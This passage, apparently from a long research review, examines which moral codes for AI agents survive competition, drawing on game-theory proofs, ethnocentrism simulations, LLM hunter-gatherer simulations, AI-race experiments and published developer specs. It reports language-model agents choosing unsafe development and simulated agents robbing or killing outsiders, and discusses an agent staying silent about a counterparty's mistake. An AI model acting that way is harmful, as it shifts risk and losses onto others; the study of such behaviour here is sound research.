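Wang and Wu illustrate this with a game in which the best roles give 4 and 2, and each side gets nothing if both take the better one. In an example with numbers that fit their conditions, 20% of agents are morally constrained selfish and the rest belong to a rival type. Half of all agents carry label A, and 40% of those are morally constrained selfish. Everyone with label B is a rival. Each A deals with a B and takes the worse role, so it gets 2 while the B gets 4.

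A morally constrained selfish agent would like to find another of its kind and toss a coin for the better role, for an average payoff of 3. But 60% of the A's it might approach are rivals, who treat only their own type well and will take the better role however the coin lands. With a rival it would average 1, so its expected payoff from leaving is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. It therefore stays where it is and keeps earning 2, while the rivals average 3.25.

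Wang and Wu prove that when codes are hidden, the morally constrained selfish type loses out to some rival in every game with only one best pair of roles, if those roles pay unequally, so the result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. They add that this type can fail in other games too. The proof doesn't cover the first payoff table, because its best result pays both roles equally.

A parochial efficient agent in the same position would leave, because its current deal is worth nothing to it and any chance of meeting its own kind is an improvement. In every stable outcome, partners therefore carry the same label, and wherever parochial efficient agents are present, pairs reach the highest total. Agents who share a label make the same agreements whatever their type, so nobody with that label can earn more on average than the parochial efficient agents do.

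So a code that is impartial within a group can win where a code that is impartial toward everyone loses. The group in this theorem is everyone who follows the code, rather than a nation or a developer's customers, and any company could join by adopting the code.

But an agent that leaves its partner in the example expects 1.8 instead of 2 until agents of its kind have found each other. Wang and Wu describe the stable outcomes and only sketch how a population might reach them. Companies that judge agents by early results might drop the code before its benefits appeared.

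In the model, a group also loses no deals by turning down outsiders, because everyone finds a partner. In a market where everyone else follows S and earns 8 per deal, a group that uses L and deals only with its own members earns 10 per deal, so it stays ahead only if it closes more than 80% as many deals as the others do. A group of only a few companies would have trouble doing that if they needed dozens of different suppliers.

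The theorem also gives no reason to expect parochial agents to treat outsiders decently when they must deal with them. By definition, such an agent doesn't care what happens in those deals, either to its partner or to itself, which is a large gap in a moral code. The theorem also guarantees only that parochial agents never fall behind, so they could share a population indefinitely with other types that do equally well.

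A final example in the paper shows that people can care about each other without being alike. Two types, each half the population, play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 3. Players care about their partner only if the partner belongs to the other type. They pair up with the other type and cooperate, and no small group of newcomers can do better. If one type becomes too common, its surplus members have to play each other and get only 3, which restores the balance. Something similar might hold between agents that only buy and agents that only sell, since each needs the other.

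Some indirect evidence suggests that partner choice matters. Wang and Wu report that laboratory experiments commonly find more cooperation when people can choose whom to play with. They consider the evidence for an unconditional preference for efficiency inconclusive. Their theory suggests comparing how people treat their current partners with how they treat others in otherwise identical choices, a comparison that is hard to make in standard experiments with assigned partners.

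### How strong a moral motive should be

Both models so far allow any preferences. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, asked which recognisably moral motives would survive. They started from moral foundations theory, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, which traces moral judgment to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They treated each foundation as a bonus that a person feels, on top of the material payoff, for acting in a certain way. In their model, people meet at random, see each other's motives, and choose between two actions.

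Fairness adds a bonus to whichever action gives the two sides more equal payoffs. Loyalty depends on whether the other side takes what the paper calls the Kantian action, the one that gives the highest payoff if both sides take it. If they do, loyalty rewards doing what is best for them, and if they don't, what is worst for them.

In the first payoff table, L is the Kantian action, and the two motives have exactly the same effect. Both add a bonus x for following L against L and a bonus y for following S against S:

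| | Against L | Against S |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that follows L feels it gets | 10 + x | 5 |
| An agent that follows S feels it gets | 13 | 8 + y |

The original payoffs still decide which code spreads.

Avataneo and colleagues found that fairness and loyalty are stable, at suitable strengths, in every type of game they considered that has a stable motive at all. Care, which rewards whatever is best for the other side, isn't stable in some of them. They also found that a designer who wants to get every improvement that can last, while teaching as few principles as possible, needs to teach only fairness or only loyalty. Their test of stability is fairly weak, because it allows a rare newcomer to tie with everyone else and assumes that existing members keep treating each other as they did before it arrived.

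The bonus x, which measures the strength of the motive, must be exactly 3. Followers of L must be willing to use L with each other, so x must be at least 3, the gain from switching to S. They must also be willing to use S against anyone who follows L only part of the time, so x can be at most 3.

An agent with x = 6 and y = 0 prefers L as long as the other side uses L more than half the time. Such agents will therefore always use L with a rival that uses L in just over half its deals. That rival earns almost 11.5, while followers of L earn 10 from each other, so it spreads even though others can see its motives.

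Avataneo and colleagues call a motive that stays stable however much its bonus grows "moral overdrive". Each of the five motives they study can do this in some game, but they prove that it never happens in a game where the motive makes people better off than self-interest would. So morality can't be an overriding concern in the games where it helps. An absolute ban on exploiting anybody would not be stable there, because agents that exploit now and then would learn how much they could get away with.

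A developer that can't be sure of setting the bonus at exactly 3 would do better to make the motive slightly too strong than slightly too weak. With a bonus of 3.1, a rival needs to use L about 97% of the time to keep receiving L, and it earns only about 10.1. With a bonus of 2.9, S becomes the better reply to L, and everyone ends up with 8. These results are for a single meeting. An agent that could check the other side's record might be strict with repeat offenders without weakening its own motive.

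The paper's kind of loyalty is quite different from an agent's loyalty to its principal. It is owed to the other party in the interaction, and only while that party behaves well. Avataneo and colleagues defend this condition by pointing out that an employee who reports an employer's crimes isn't disloyal. They also concede that loyalty usually means favouring one's own group, and that their model has no groups. In the packaging deal, the seller's agent kept quiet about the buyer's mistake out of loyalty to its principal. Loyalty in the paper's sense would have given it a reason to correct the mistake, since the buyer's agent had just corrected the seller's. So the theorem supports something more like reciprocity, and gives no support to the idea that teaching agents to be loyal to their clients is enough.

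Their version of authority is more like S. It rewards whatever gives an agent the biggest lead over the other side, as customers do if they judge agents only by who came out ahead in each deal. It is the only one of the five motives that isn't stable in a prisoner's dilemma.

All of this assumes that agents can see each other's motives. Avataneo and colleagues think this is reasonable for people, and cite an experiment in which strangers predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma much better after talking for as little as ten minutes. Software has no facial expressions or involuntary tells, and a developer can train an agent to sound trustworthy. Software agents would need some other way to reveal their motives, such as an inspection.

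They also considered people who usually, but not always, see each other's motives. If each side sees the other's motive independently, no motive is stable in a prisoner's dilemma. If either both sides see each other's motives or neither does, stable motives still exist. This suggests that a marketplace for AI agents should verify both sides of a deal together, rather than let each company check its counterpart when it can.

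### Universalising with one's own kind

A Homo moralis agent considers what would happen if the other side acted the same way, and gives this a weight equal to the degree of assortment. In *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, Alger and Lehmann examined what happens to that weight when agents can see each other's values.

If agents see each other's weights but can't adjust their own in response, the stable weight is above the assortment when restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more worthwhile, and below it when restraint by one side makes restraint by the other less worthwhile. In the advocacy example it does neither, because a client loses 4 per unit of the other side's pressing however hard its own agent presses. The stable level of pressing is therefore still 3 − 2r, as when values were hidden. A weight of 1, which is complete universalising,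 never survives in this case.

The outcome changes when agents can have one weight for their own type and another for other types. Alger and Lehmann show that no rival can invade a type that universalises completely with its own kind and gives other types the weight that would be stable if agents saw each other's values but had no assortment. In the advocacy example, such a type presses at 1 against its own kind and at 3 against other types. A rare rival then gets at most −3 from nearly all its deals, while the existing agents get 1 from nearly all of theirs.

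With such a large gap, the code can be much gentler to strangers. If it presses against them at z, the most a rival can earn from it is 9 − 4z, which is less than 1 whenever z is above 2. So followers of the code could move almost halfway from full selfishness to full restraint towards strangers and still keep every rival out. Alger and Lehmann found similar leeway in an example with an assortment of one half, where efforts reinforce each other. Their basic solution gave strangers a weight of about 0.22, but any weight up to about 0.6 was also safe.

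This is more favorable to L than Wang and Wu's theorem, because it doesn't require followers to ignore strangers' interests completely. But the same leeway makes a great many codes stable, including much harsher ones. Alger and Lehmann couldn't show that a population would move toward any of them, so which code prevails may depend on which was established first.

The model's definition of "own kind" also creates a practical difficulty, because a type with even slightly different weights counts as a stranger. If two developers wrote nearly identical versions of L, their agents would press each other at the harsher level. The same could happen between old and new versions of one agent. Developers could use a broader test of who counts as a fellow follower, but followers of S would find it easier to pass.

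Whether a code should treat everyone alike may also depend on how long relationships last. Wang and Wu cite a 2026 working paper by Michelle Avataneo which, by their account, finds that evolution favours moral universalism when people are unlikely to deal with the same partner again, and particularism when they are likely to. If that holds for AI agents, a marketplace of one-off deals between strangers would suit an even-handed code better, while long supply relationships would encourage special treatment for regular partners. In Binmore's account, though, repeated dealing gives companies their reason to keep to L.

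## Computer simulations of impartial and group-favouring agents

Alger and Lehmann could say which codes are stable but not which of them a population would reach. Like most of the other theorems, theirs assumes one rival to an established code and a population so large that chance effects average out. In a computer simulation, a researcher can start several codes at once among a limited number of agents, give each agent a location and neighbours, let codes be copied with mistakes, and see which ones spread. A simulation can show that an outcome is possible, or what it depends on, but it can't rule an outcome out in general, because its results hold only for the settings the researcher tried.

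### Four ways to treat insiders and outsiders

In 2006 Ross Hammond and the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simulation of ethnocentrism, the habit of favouring one's own group. Each agent has one of four tags, which are visible to other agents but mean nothing in themselves. It also has one rule for whether to help agents with its own tag and another for whether to help everyone else, which makes four possible strategies.

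| Strategy | Helps its own tag | Helps other tags | Average final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

The agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose opposite edges join, so every cell has four neighbours. The grid starts empty. In each cycle, one newcomer with random traits first arrives in a random empty cell. Each agent then interacts once with each neighbour. An agent's chance of reproducing starts each cycle at 12%, falls by one percentage point for every neighbour it helps, and rises by three for every neighbour that helps it. Agents then take turns, in random order, trying to place a copy of themselves in an empty neighbouring cell, and each trait of the copy has a 0.5% chance of changing. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

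The shares in the table are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles. They changed little when Hammond and Axelrod doubled and halved the size of the grid, the number of tags, the cost of helping and other settings.

Helping has the same structure as following L in the first payoff table. But help in this model is worth three times what the helper gives up, compared with only 5/3 times (about 1.7) in the L and S example.

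Because copies settle next to the original, an agent's neighbours are mostly copies of itself. This assortment arises without agents choosing partners, and it is why selfish agents lose. An agent that exchanges help with all four neighbours has a 20% chance of reproducing, while a selfish agent surrounded by its own copies has a 12% chance, slightly above the 10% death rate.

### Why helping everyone works early and fails later

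Humanitarians do about as well as ethnocentrics at first. In 50 further runs of the model that tracked every cycle, humanitarians had a clear early lead in 16, ethnocentrics had one in 16, and neither did in the other 18. But ethnocentrics pulled away in every run at around cycle 300, and by cycle 1,000 they made up 73% of the population and humanitarians 17%.

The grid also fills up around cycle 300. Before then, clusters of agents are separate, and agents interact almost only with others that share their tag. Humanitarians and ethnocentrics behave identically in those interactions, so chance determines which group leads. Once the clusters meet, nearly a fifth of interactions are between agents with different tags.

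Each agent on a straight border between a humanitarian cluster and an ethnocentric one has three neighbours on its own side and one across. The humanitarian gains 6 percentage points by exchanging help with the three and loses 1 by helping the outsider, who gives nothing back, so its chance of reproducing is 17%. The ethnocentric gains the same 6 points and 3 more from the humanitarian's help, so its chance is 21%. When a cell near the border falls empty, the ethnocentrics are therefore more likely to fill it.

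Hammond and Axelrod had stressed a different advantage of ethnocentrics, that they are better at holding off selfish free-riders. The later runs suggest that this is not why humanitarians lose. Humanitarians declined as ethnocentrics grew in number, and changes in the number of selfish agents explained essentially none of that relationship. Humanitarians also did well against selfish agents when ethnocentrics were excluded from the grid, averaging 1,517 agents to the selfish strategy's 143. When ethnocentrics were their only rivals, humanitarians averaged 257 agents to the ethnocentrics' 1,369.

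Yet a world of only humanitarians supports the most agents, an average of 1,707, compared with 1,615 for ethnocentrics alone and 659 for selfish agents alone. If population size measures how well everyone is doing, helping everybody is the best code for all to follow, even though it loses to a group-favouring code. The ethnocentric population is only about 5% smaller than the humanitarian one, while the selfish population is over 60% smaller.

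When the first 20 newcomers were all humanitarian, humanitarians led for a while, but ethnocentrics were dominant by about cycle 300. Adding the same 20 newcomers after cycle 100 made almost no difference. Establishing L early in a market may likewise not be enough if agents can tell insiders from outsiders and a group-favouring version is available.

### Settings that weaken the result

Lowering the benefit of help from 3 points to 2.5, 2 or 1.5 left the ranking broadly unchanged. At 1.5 the selfish started to do better, but not well enough to dominate. The border arithmetic suggests this is because a humanitarian facing a selfish cluster has the better chance of reproducing only if help gives the recipient more than twice what the helper gives up. The ratio in the L and S example is only 1.7, so on this grid followers of S would have the better chance along a straight border.

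The grid accounts for much of the result. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, points out that agents deal only with immediate neighbours, most of whom are clones, so a tag is a rough guide to whether a neighbour is a clone. Ethnocentrics beat humanitarians because they refuse to help only agents that aren't clones. But agents that could identify their kin more accurately beat the ethnocentrics. Jansson concludes that simple kin selection explains the result, and that we can learn little about ethnocentrism from the model. His program, *Variations on the Ethnocentrism Model of Hammond and Axelrod 1.0.0*, can give agents up to 24 neighbours or let the whole population mix.

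This objection matters less for AI agents than for people. A shared accent is weak evidence of shared morals, but two agents from one developer may well run the same code, in which case a label identifying the developer is a good guide to kinship in Jansson's sense. So his correction suggests that the strongest rival to a code that helps everyone is one that helps only its own copies, much like the parochial types in the theorems.

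Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the tags and found that more cooperation evolved without them. So local interaction alone can make cooperation possible in the model, without groups. Bausch also varied the geographical assumptions and found that Hammond and Axelrod's results were sensitive to them. In related models without geography, agents evolve to favour their own tag only if there are a great many tags and mutation works in particular ways.

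Inheritance is another assumption that fits companies badly. In Hammond and Axelrod's model, strategies spread only by birth into empty cells, while a company replaces the agent it already has. *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) studies cultural change within a single generation, which is closer to how companies replace agents.

None of these agents values its code for its own sake. *New study helps explain why people cooperate when no one is looking* (2023), a Santa Fe Institute summary, describes a simulation by Victor Odouard and two colleagues that comes closer to what rule consequentialists mean by internalization, because some of its agents keep to norms even against their own interests. Earlier simulations had usually started with many such agents, but this one started with few and allowed them to die out. They almost always survived,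 though only as a small minority, and their presence led others to cooperate more. A few very cooperative groups then outcompeted the rest. If that is right, a code might govern most people's conduct even if few accept it for its own sake. But the effect relies on competition between groups, and companies that trade across the whole market don't form groups of that kind.

### Language models as hunter-gatherers

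Agents in the simulations so far follow fixed rules. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can instead read a description of its values and situation and decide what to do. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used such models to play a small band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. The version of the paper accepted for a 2026 conference reports 20 runs.

Each run starts with eight agents, two of each of four moral types:

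- Universal agents care about everyone and never rob or fight, even when someone has exploited them.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who care about others in return.
- Kin-focused agents care only about relatives and may rob or kill anyone else.
- Selfish agents want to live long and have many children, but do nothing for the children once they are born.

The agents gather plants, hunt animals that usually take about four hunters to bring down, message each other, share food, fight and rob. They live for at most 20 steps and a run lasts 80, so a type can survive to the end only through its descendants, who always inherit their parent's type. A newborn has so little health that it usually needs an adult to feed it.

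In the baseline setting, food is plentiful, agents have two rounds of talking and sharing before each round of hunting, and everyone can see everyone else's type. The other three settings each change one of these things. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
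| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

In two runs, one with scarce food and one with less talk, everybody died.

In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, selfish agents survived least often overall, but they did as well as reciprocal agents in the baseline and better than kin-focused agents in two other settings. These results are weaker than the paper's conclusion that selfishness does badly in every setting. Each setting had four runs, and the gap between two types is often a single run.

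Their more original finding is that judging others can be a disadvantage. When types are hidden, reciprocal agents have to guess who deserves their help, and they sometimes lose a partner by mistaking a cooperative agent for a selfish one. Universal agents don't need to guess, and because they treat everybody well, nobody misreads them for long. They survived in all four runs with hidden types. A type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all four one time in 16, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Zhou and colleagues also claim that judging is a disadvantage and universal agents lead in the setting with less talk, but there reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two.

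The idea still adds something useful to the theorems. Earlier, followers of L needed to be wary of S, but they lost only a small, fixed amount by doing so. In this simulation the larger danger is wrongly shunning a good partner. An AI agent that screens its counterparts strictly could lose more by rejecting good deals than it saves by avoiding cheats.

### Why the selfish lost

In the basic payoff model, S drives out L from any starting point. Most of the apparent conflict between this result and the hunter-gatherers disappears when we consider who they are and what they can do.

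The kin-focused type, which is devoted to its own kin and ruthless towards outsiders, matches S better than the selfish type does, because followers of S are loyal to their principals. Selfish hunter-gatherers neglect their own children, and since the type can continue only through those children, they would struggle even if nobody else objected to them. The universal type resembles L, since its members tend their own families and harm no one, and when a life was at stake they gave food more readily to relatives than to others. On this reading S beat L in the baseline, by six runs to four. Zhou and colleagues say that the kin-focused agents lived partly off the universal agents' early generosity, as S lives off L in the payoff table. When they repeated this setting with two other language models, kin-focused agents again won most often.

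The band also punishes cheats in ways that a market may not. Its eight agents remember each other and can see each other's types, so they deal with each other repeatedly, as in Binmore's account. In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed at the first step that the others band together to eliminate the two selfish agents, and both were dead by step 15. Selfish agents also hurt themselves by attacking each other. The payoff models predict the same result under these conditions, because in them L drove out S once everyone distrusted S and S's followers fared badly together.

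Some of the agents' vigilance came from the researchers, because Zhou and colleagues wrote the form on which every agent keeps its memory. The form includes a prompt to record whether the agent that killed an animal shared the meat fairly or took a free ride, and an instruction to start planning retaliation if three steps pass without sharing. An agent with a blank memory might have let more cheating go. The packaging buyer could not have recorded any cheating, having never learned that anyone had kept quiet about the misread clause.

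This also explains why hiding agents' types didn't save the selfish families, although hidden codes generally favour S in the theorems. Zhou and colleagues hid only the labels, so agents could still see how others behaved. Selfish families lasted about 30 steps longer than when types were visible, until others noticed that they never shared.

Finally, the simulation doesn't test whether a few kin-focused or selfish newcomers could spread through an established population of universal agents. Each type starts with a quarter of the population, and since children never differ from their parents, a type that dies out can't come back.

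### Other populations of language models

The outcome can depend on which language model the agents run on. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents chose how much to give each other over ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only unreliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

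Selection may not have caused those trends. A model might tend to write more generous strategies each time it drafts a new one, regardless of which earlier strategies succeeded. The market study therefore adds a neutral condition without selection to measure how much agents change anyway. Its agents also don't know the rules of the market, so they can't plan around them. A neutral condition would also help with real products. If developers use one model to write the next agent's instructions, a code could spread because the model tends to write it rather than because customers reward it.

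The closest match to companies copying each other's agents is *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). Its simulated users pick a language model and tell it to act either collectively or selfishly. They then play three games in which individuals can gain at the group's expense, and less successful users copy more successful ones for 2,000 generations. Selection depends on how many games go into each score. With few games, a user's score depends heavily on the luck of landing in a good group, so selection can act on groups as well as individuals. With many games, the luck averages out and selection favours whatever does best on average against arbitrary opponents. The first case applies to a company that judges its agent by a handful of deals, and the second to companies in a marketplace that publishes averages over thousands of deals.

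Researchers also choose what counts as winning. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) compares language-model agents that compete to survive with agents that all survive but compete for mates. Attacks disappeared completely when the agents competed for mates, although nobody had given them different values or told them how to behave.

The same is true of every simulation here, because the researchers chose the payoffs and who met whom. Hammond and Axelrod gave the recipient of help three times what the helper lost, and placed copies next to each other. Zhou and colleagues set most of their agents' traits by common sense about how the quantities should relate, and made hunting take about four agents. When they made food scarce or allowed only one round of talk, the reciprocal type did best instead of the kin-focused one. To know which of these conditions a market for AI agents resembles,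 someone would have to measure how often the same companies meet again, how much they see of each other's conduct, and what they look at when they switch agents.

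## Experiments on races, and what AI developers have done

Economists can use laboratory experiments to control what people know about each other's results before they copy anyone. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) ran markets in which each player chose how much to produce, as firms do in Vega-Redondo's theorem, and varied what the players knew. Some players copied successful rivals when they had the information to do so, and their markets became more competitive. Others worked out the best response to what the rest had done. Players who knew more about demand and costs competed less overall.

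Details about rivals had the opposite effect. In Huck, Normann and Oechssler's *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (2000), firms that saw what each rival had done and earned competed harder than firms that saw only averages.

### Whose results people copy

In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) had 162 people play in markets of three for 60 rounds, with new partners each round. Players chose among five actions, which stood for outputs from 20 to 40 units, and knew only that their payoff depended on their own choice and the choices of two others. Each player kept one of three roles throughout. To separate two kinds of comparison, the experiment showed some players the results of the other two people in their market after every round, others the results of people with the same role in different markets, and a third group both.

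If all three firms make 30 units, which is the Nash equilibrium, each earns 900. If one of them moves to 40, it earns 800 and the other two earn 600. A player who sees only this market will conclude that 40 units is the better choice, but one who sees that people in the same role elsewhere earned 900 with 30 units will conclude the opposite. If all three firms make 40 units, none of them earns anything.

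As theory predicted, profits were lowest among players who saw only their direct rivals. They were highest among those who saw only other markets, where play stayed roughly at the Nash equilibrium. Players who saw both fell in between. Apesteguia and colleagues also found that players were more likely to copy when the payoff gap was larger, as Fontanari's proof requires. But some players copied no more often than a random device would have, while others copied almost all the time.

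This supports the earlier calculation about distrust, in which a company would copy S if it compared the two sides of each deal but not if it compared agents across the whole market. The wider comparison helps L only if something has already made S unprofitable on average. With the first payoff table, S earns more in both comparisons.

Fierce competition may not last if the same people keep playing. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that firms in markets of two or three came close to selling at cost within 50 rounds, about as long as earlier experiments had run. When the game was extended to 1,200 rounds, players moved from copying to collusion. Collusion is bad for customers in a real market, but the equivalent in the L and S example would be a return to L. That return could take a long time. If companies compared agents once a quarter, 50 rounds would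 take more than 12 years and 1,200 rounds would take 300.

### A model of an AI race

In 2020 The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts published an idealised model of a race to develop AI. Developers repeatedly choose between safe development, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe development, which is faster but may end in a setback. They copy strategies that earn more. In such models, each developer can gain from unsafe development even when it makes harm more likely.

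Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a two-player version into an experiment. A safe choice moves a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moves them 1.5 steps. In each round the players earn these amounts:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe player earns | 1 | 0.6 |
| An unsafe player earns | 2.4 | 2 |

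The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averages nine. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and players who tie split it. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earlier earnings. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk set by the researchers, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe. A player who loses the race faces no such risk.

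The table below gives the average total for a player who sticks to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Always unsafe, against a safe rival | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

A player who is always safe against an unsafe rival earns 5.4 at every level of risk. At a 10% risk, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's strategy, as in the version of the L and S example with distrust. In a large population that met at random, safe development would spread at the 60% level once about 68% of players were using it. At the 90% level, about 3% would be enough.

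A player who always chooses safe can be exploited, which this table does not show. A player who chooses unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival's last choice finishes half a step ahead of an always-safe rival and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one unsafe choice brings a 10% chance of a setback, but the player still expects to earn about 99, while two players who are always safe earn 59 each. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always choosing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three levels.

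The same thing happened in the advocacy example, where an agent that pressed much too hard did badly but one that pressed slightly too hard did well. Here the protection comes from starting safe and then copying the rival's last move, which is the only equilibrium strategy at 90%. This strategy is vulnerable to the drift that Jiborn described, because players who use it behave exactly like always-safe players when they meet them.

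Fernández Domingos and Han used the copying rule described earlier, with intensity β, to predict which strategies would spread. When payoffs strongly affect copying, players who are always unsafe dominate at 10%, fast starters at 60% and safe starters at 90%. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the model and estimated that it predicts unsafe choices at rates of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9%, respectively.

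### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant for a prize worth £2. After each round, players saw both sides' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The 10% group had 97 finishers, the 60% group had 104 and the 90% group had 139.

The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but after the first round about 56% of choices in both groups were unsafe. They also expected people who had accepted riskier gambles in an earlier task to take more risks in the race, but those people did not.

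The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe 64% of the time. A comparison of individual players found this difference statistically significant, but it treated paired players as independent even though they had been reacting to each other. The difference was not significant in regressions that allowed for this. Either way, the collapse in unsafe development that the model predicted at 90% did not happen. Someone who won after choosing unsafe in 56% of rounds at that level had about an even chance of losing everything.

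The rival's previous choice mattered more. In a simple regression, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise an even chance to about 70%. But some pairs may have been less careful than others throughout. When the researchers allowed each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe choices, as they had planned before collecting data, the estimated effect was less than half that in the comparable regression and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

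The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. In the simple regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe. In a more detailed regression, players who were ahead chose safe more often when both players had just chosen safe, but this result was barely significant, and only in the version that also accounted for each player's first choice. Fernández Domingos and Han present all these findings about the course of the race as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal.

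The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people copy successful strategies. Each participant played one race against one rival and never saw how other pairs had done, so nobody could copy a strategy that was winning elsewhere. The researchers added the copying in their model, and payoffs had little influence in the version that best fitted the data. Its β was 0.01, at which a player who sees someone earning 50 more adopts that person's strategy 62% of the time, compared with 50% if payoffs made no difference.

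### How language models played

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race. They directly compared the predicted rates of unsafe choices (99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9%) with the behavior of only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. When the game was about technology, that model never chose unsafe at any level. When the same rules were presented with other stories, it chose unsafe between zero and about a third of the time.

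They also ran seven more recent models. The next table shows the results for five of them alongside the prediction and the human data, which leave out the first round.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the copying model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
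| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The two OpenAI models hardly responded to the level of risk, while the three Google models became more careful as it rose. None showed the sudden switch that the copying model predicts. This mismatch doesn't refute the copying model, because it describes which strategies survive after many rounds of copying, and the AI models were choosing from a prompt.

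Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive to risk. It chose unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of unsafe choices in the first five rounds was 33%, so it must have chosen safe nearly always at 60% too, where the predicted rate was 98%. In this game, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones at 10% and worse at the other levels. So Opus 5 made the choice that is best if both sides make it, as Alger and Weibull's homo kantiensis would. A simpler rule, such as choosing unsafe whenever the stated risk is small, would produce the same pattern.

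Each model played against copies of itself, an assortment of 1, which is the condition where restraint is easiest to sustain. The races therefore don't show how a careful model would do against a reckless one. Judging by the payoffs, the careful model would do badly. When an always-safe player meets an always-unsafe player at the 60% level, the safe player earns 5.4 and the unsafe player earns 48.6.

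It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how the race stood after a move only 22% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended on which letter stood for which word. They did not report the same test for the larger models, which may have done better.

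A short instruction affected the models' choices much more than the stakes did. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six personas, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. The rate of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-seeking persona than with the most cautious one, including 82 points higher for Opus 5. People's measured taste for risk had almost no connection with their behaviour in the race. If agents in a market respond this strongly to instructions, the customer's prompt may have more influence than the developer's training on whether an agent follows L.

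The models were also less varied than people. Pham and colleagues grouped players by how the first five rounds unfolded and found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while every race by Opus 5 fell into two. If thousands of companies use a few models, a change in one model would change how a large share of the market behaves at once, as in the earlier example of a large developer that switches to S.

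In races with three, four or five copies, GPT-5 nano chose the unsafe option between 16% and 27% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of competitors. The payoffs and the prompt also changed with the size of the group, so these races don't isolate the effect of more competitors.

Unsafe development in these races differs from S because the player who takes the risk bears the setback, while S shifts losses onto someone else. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people and models react to rivals than of whether a code that protects outsiders would survive.

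### What developers ask of their agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and these are closer to moral codes in the sense used so far. In the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the wellbeing of other people it deals with. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should treat the other side honestly and considerately but leave it to look after its own interests.

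That is recognisably a limited-loyalty code, but it leaves some hard cases open. In the packaging deal, the seller's agent did not lie about the late-delivery clause. A considerate agent would point out the buyer's misreading, but one that left the buyer to look after itself might keep quiet. Under L, the agent should point it out, because the buyer stands to lose much more than the seller gains.

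OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, is mainly about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The spec covers outsiders mostly through limits on harm. In the February 2025 version, one of OpenAI's stated goals is to prevent its models from causing serious harm to users or others. In September 2025 OpenAI added guidance for agents on staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects.

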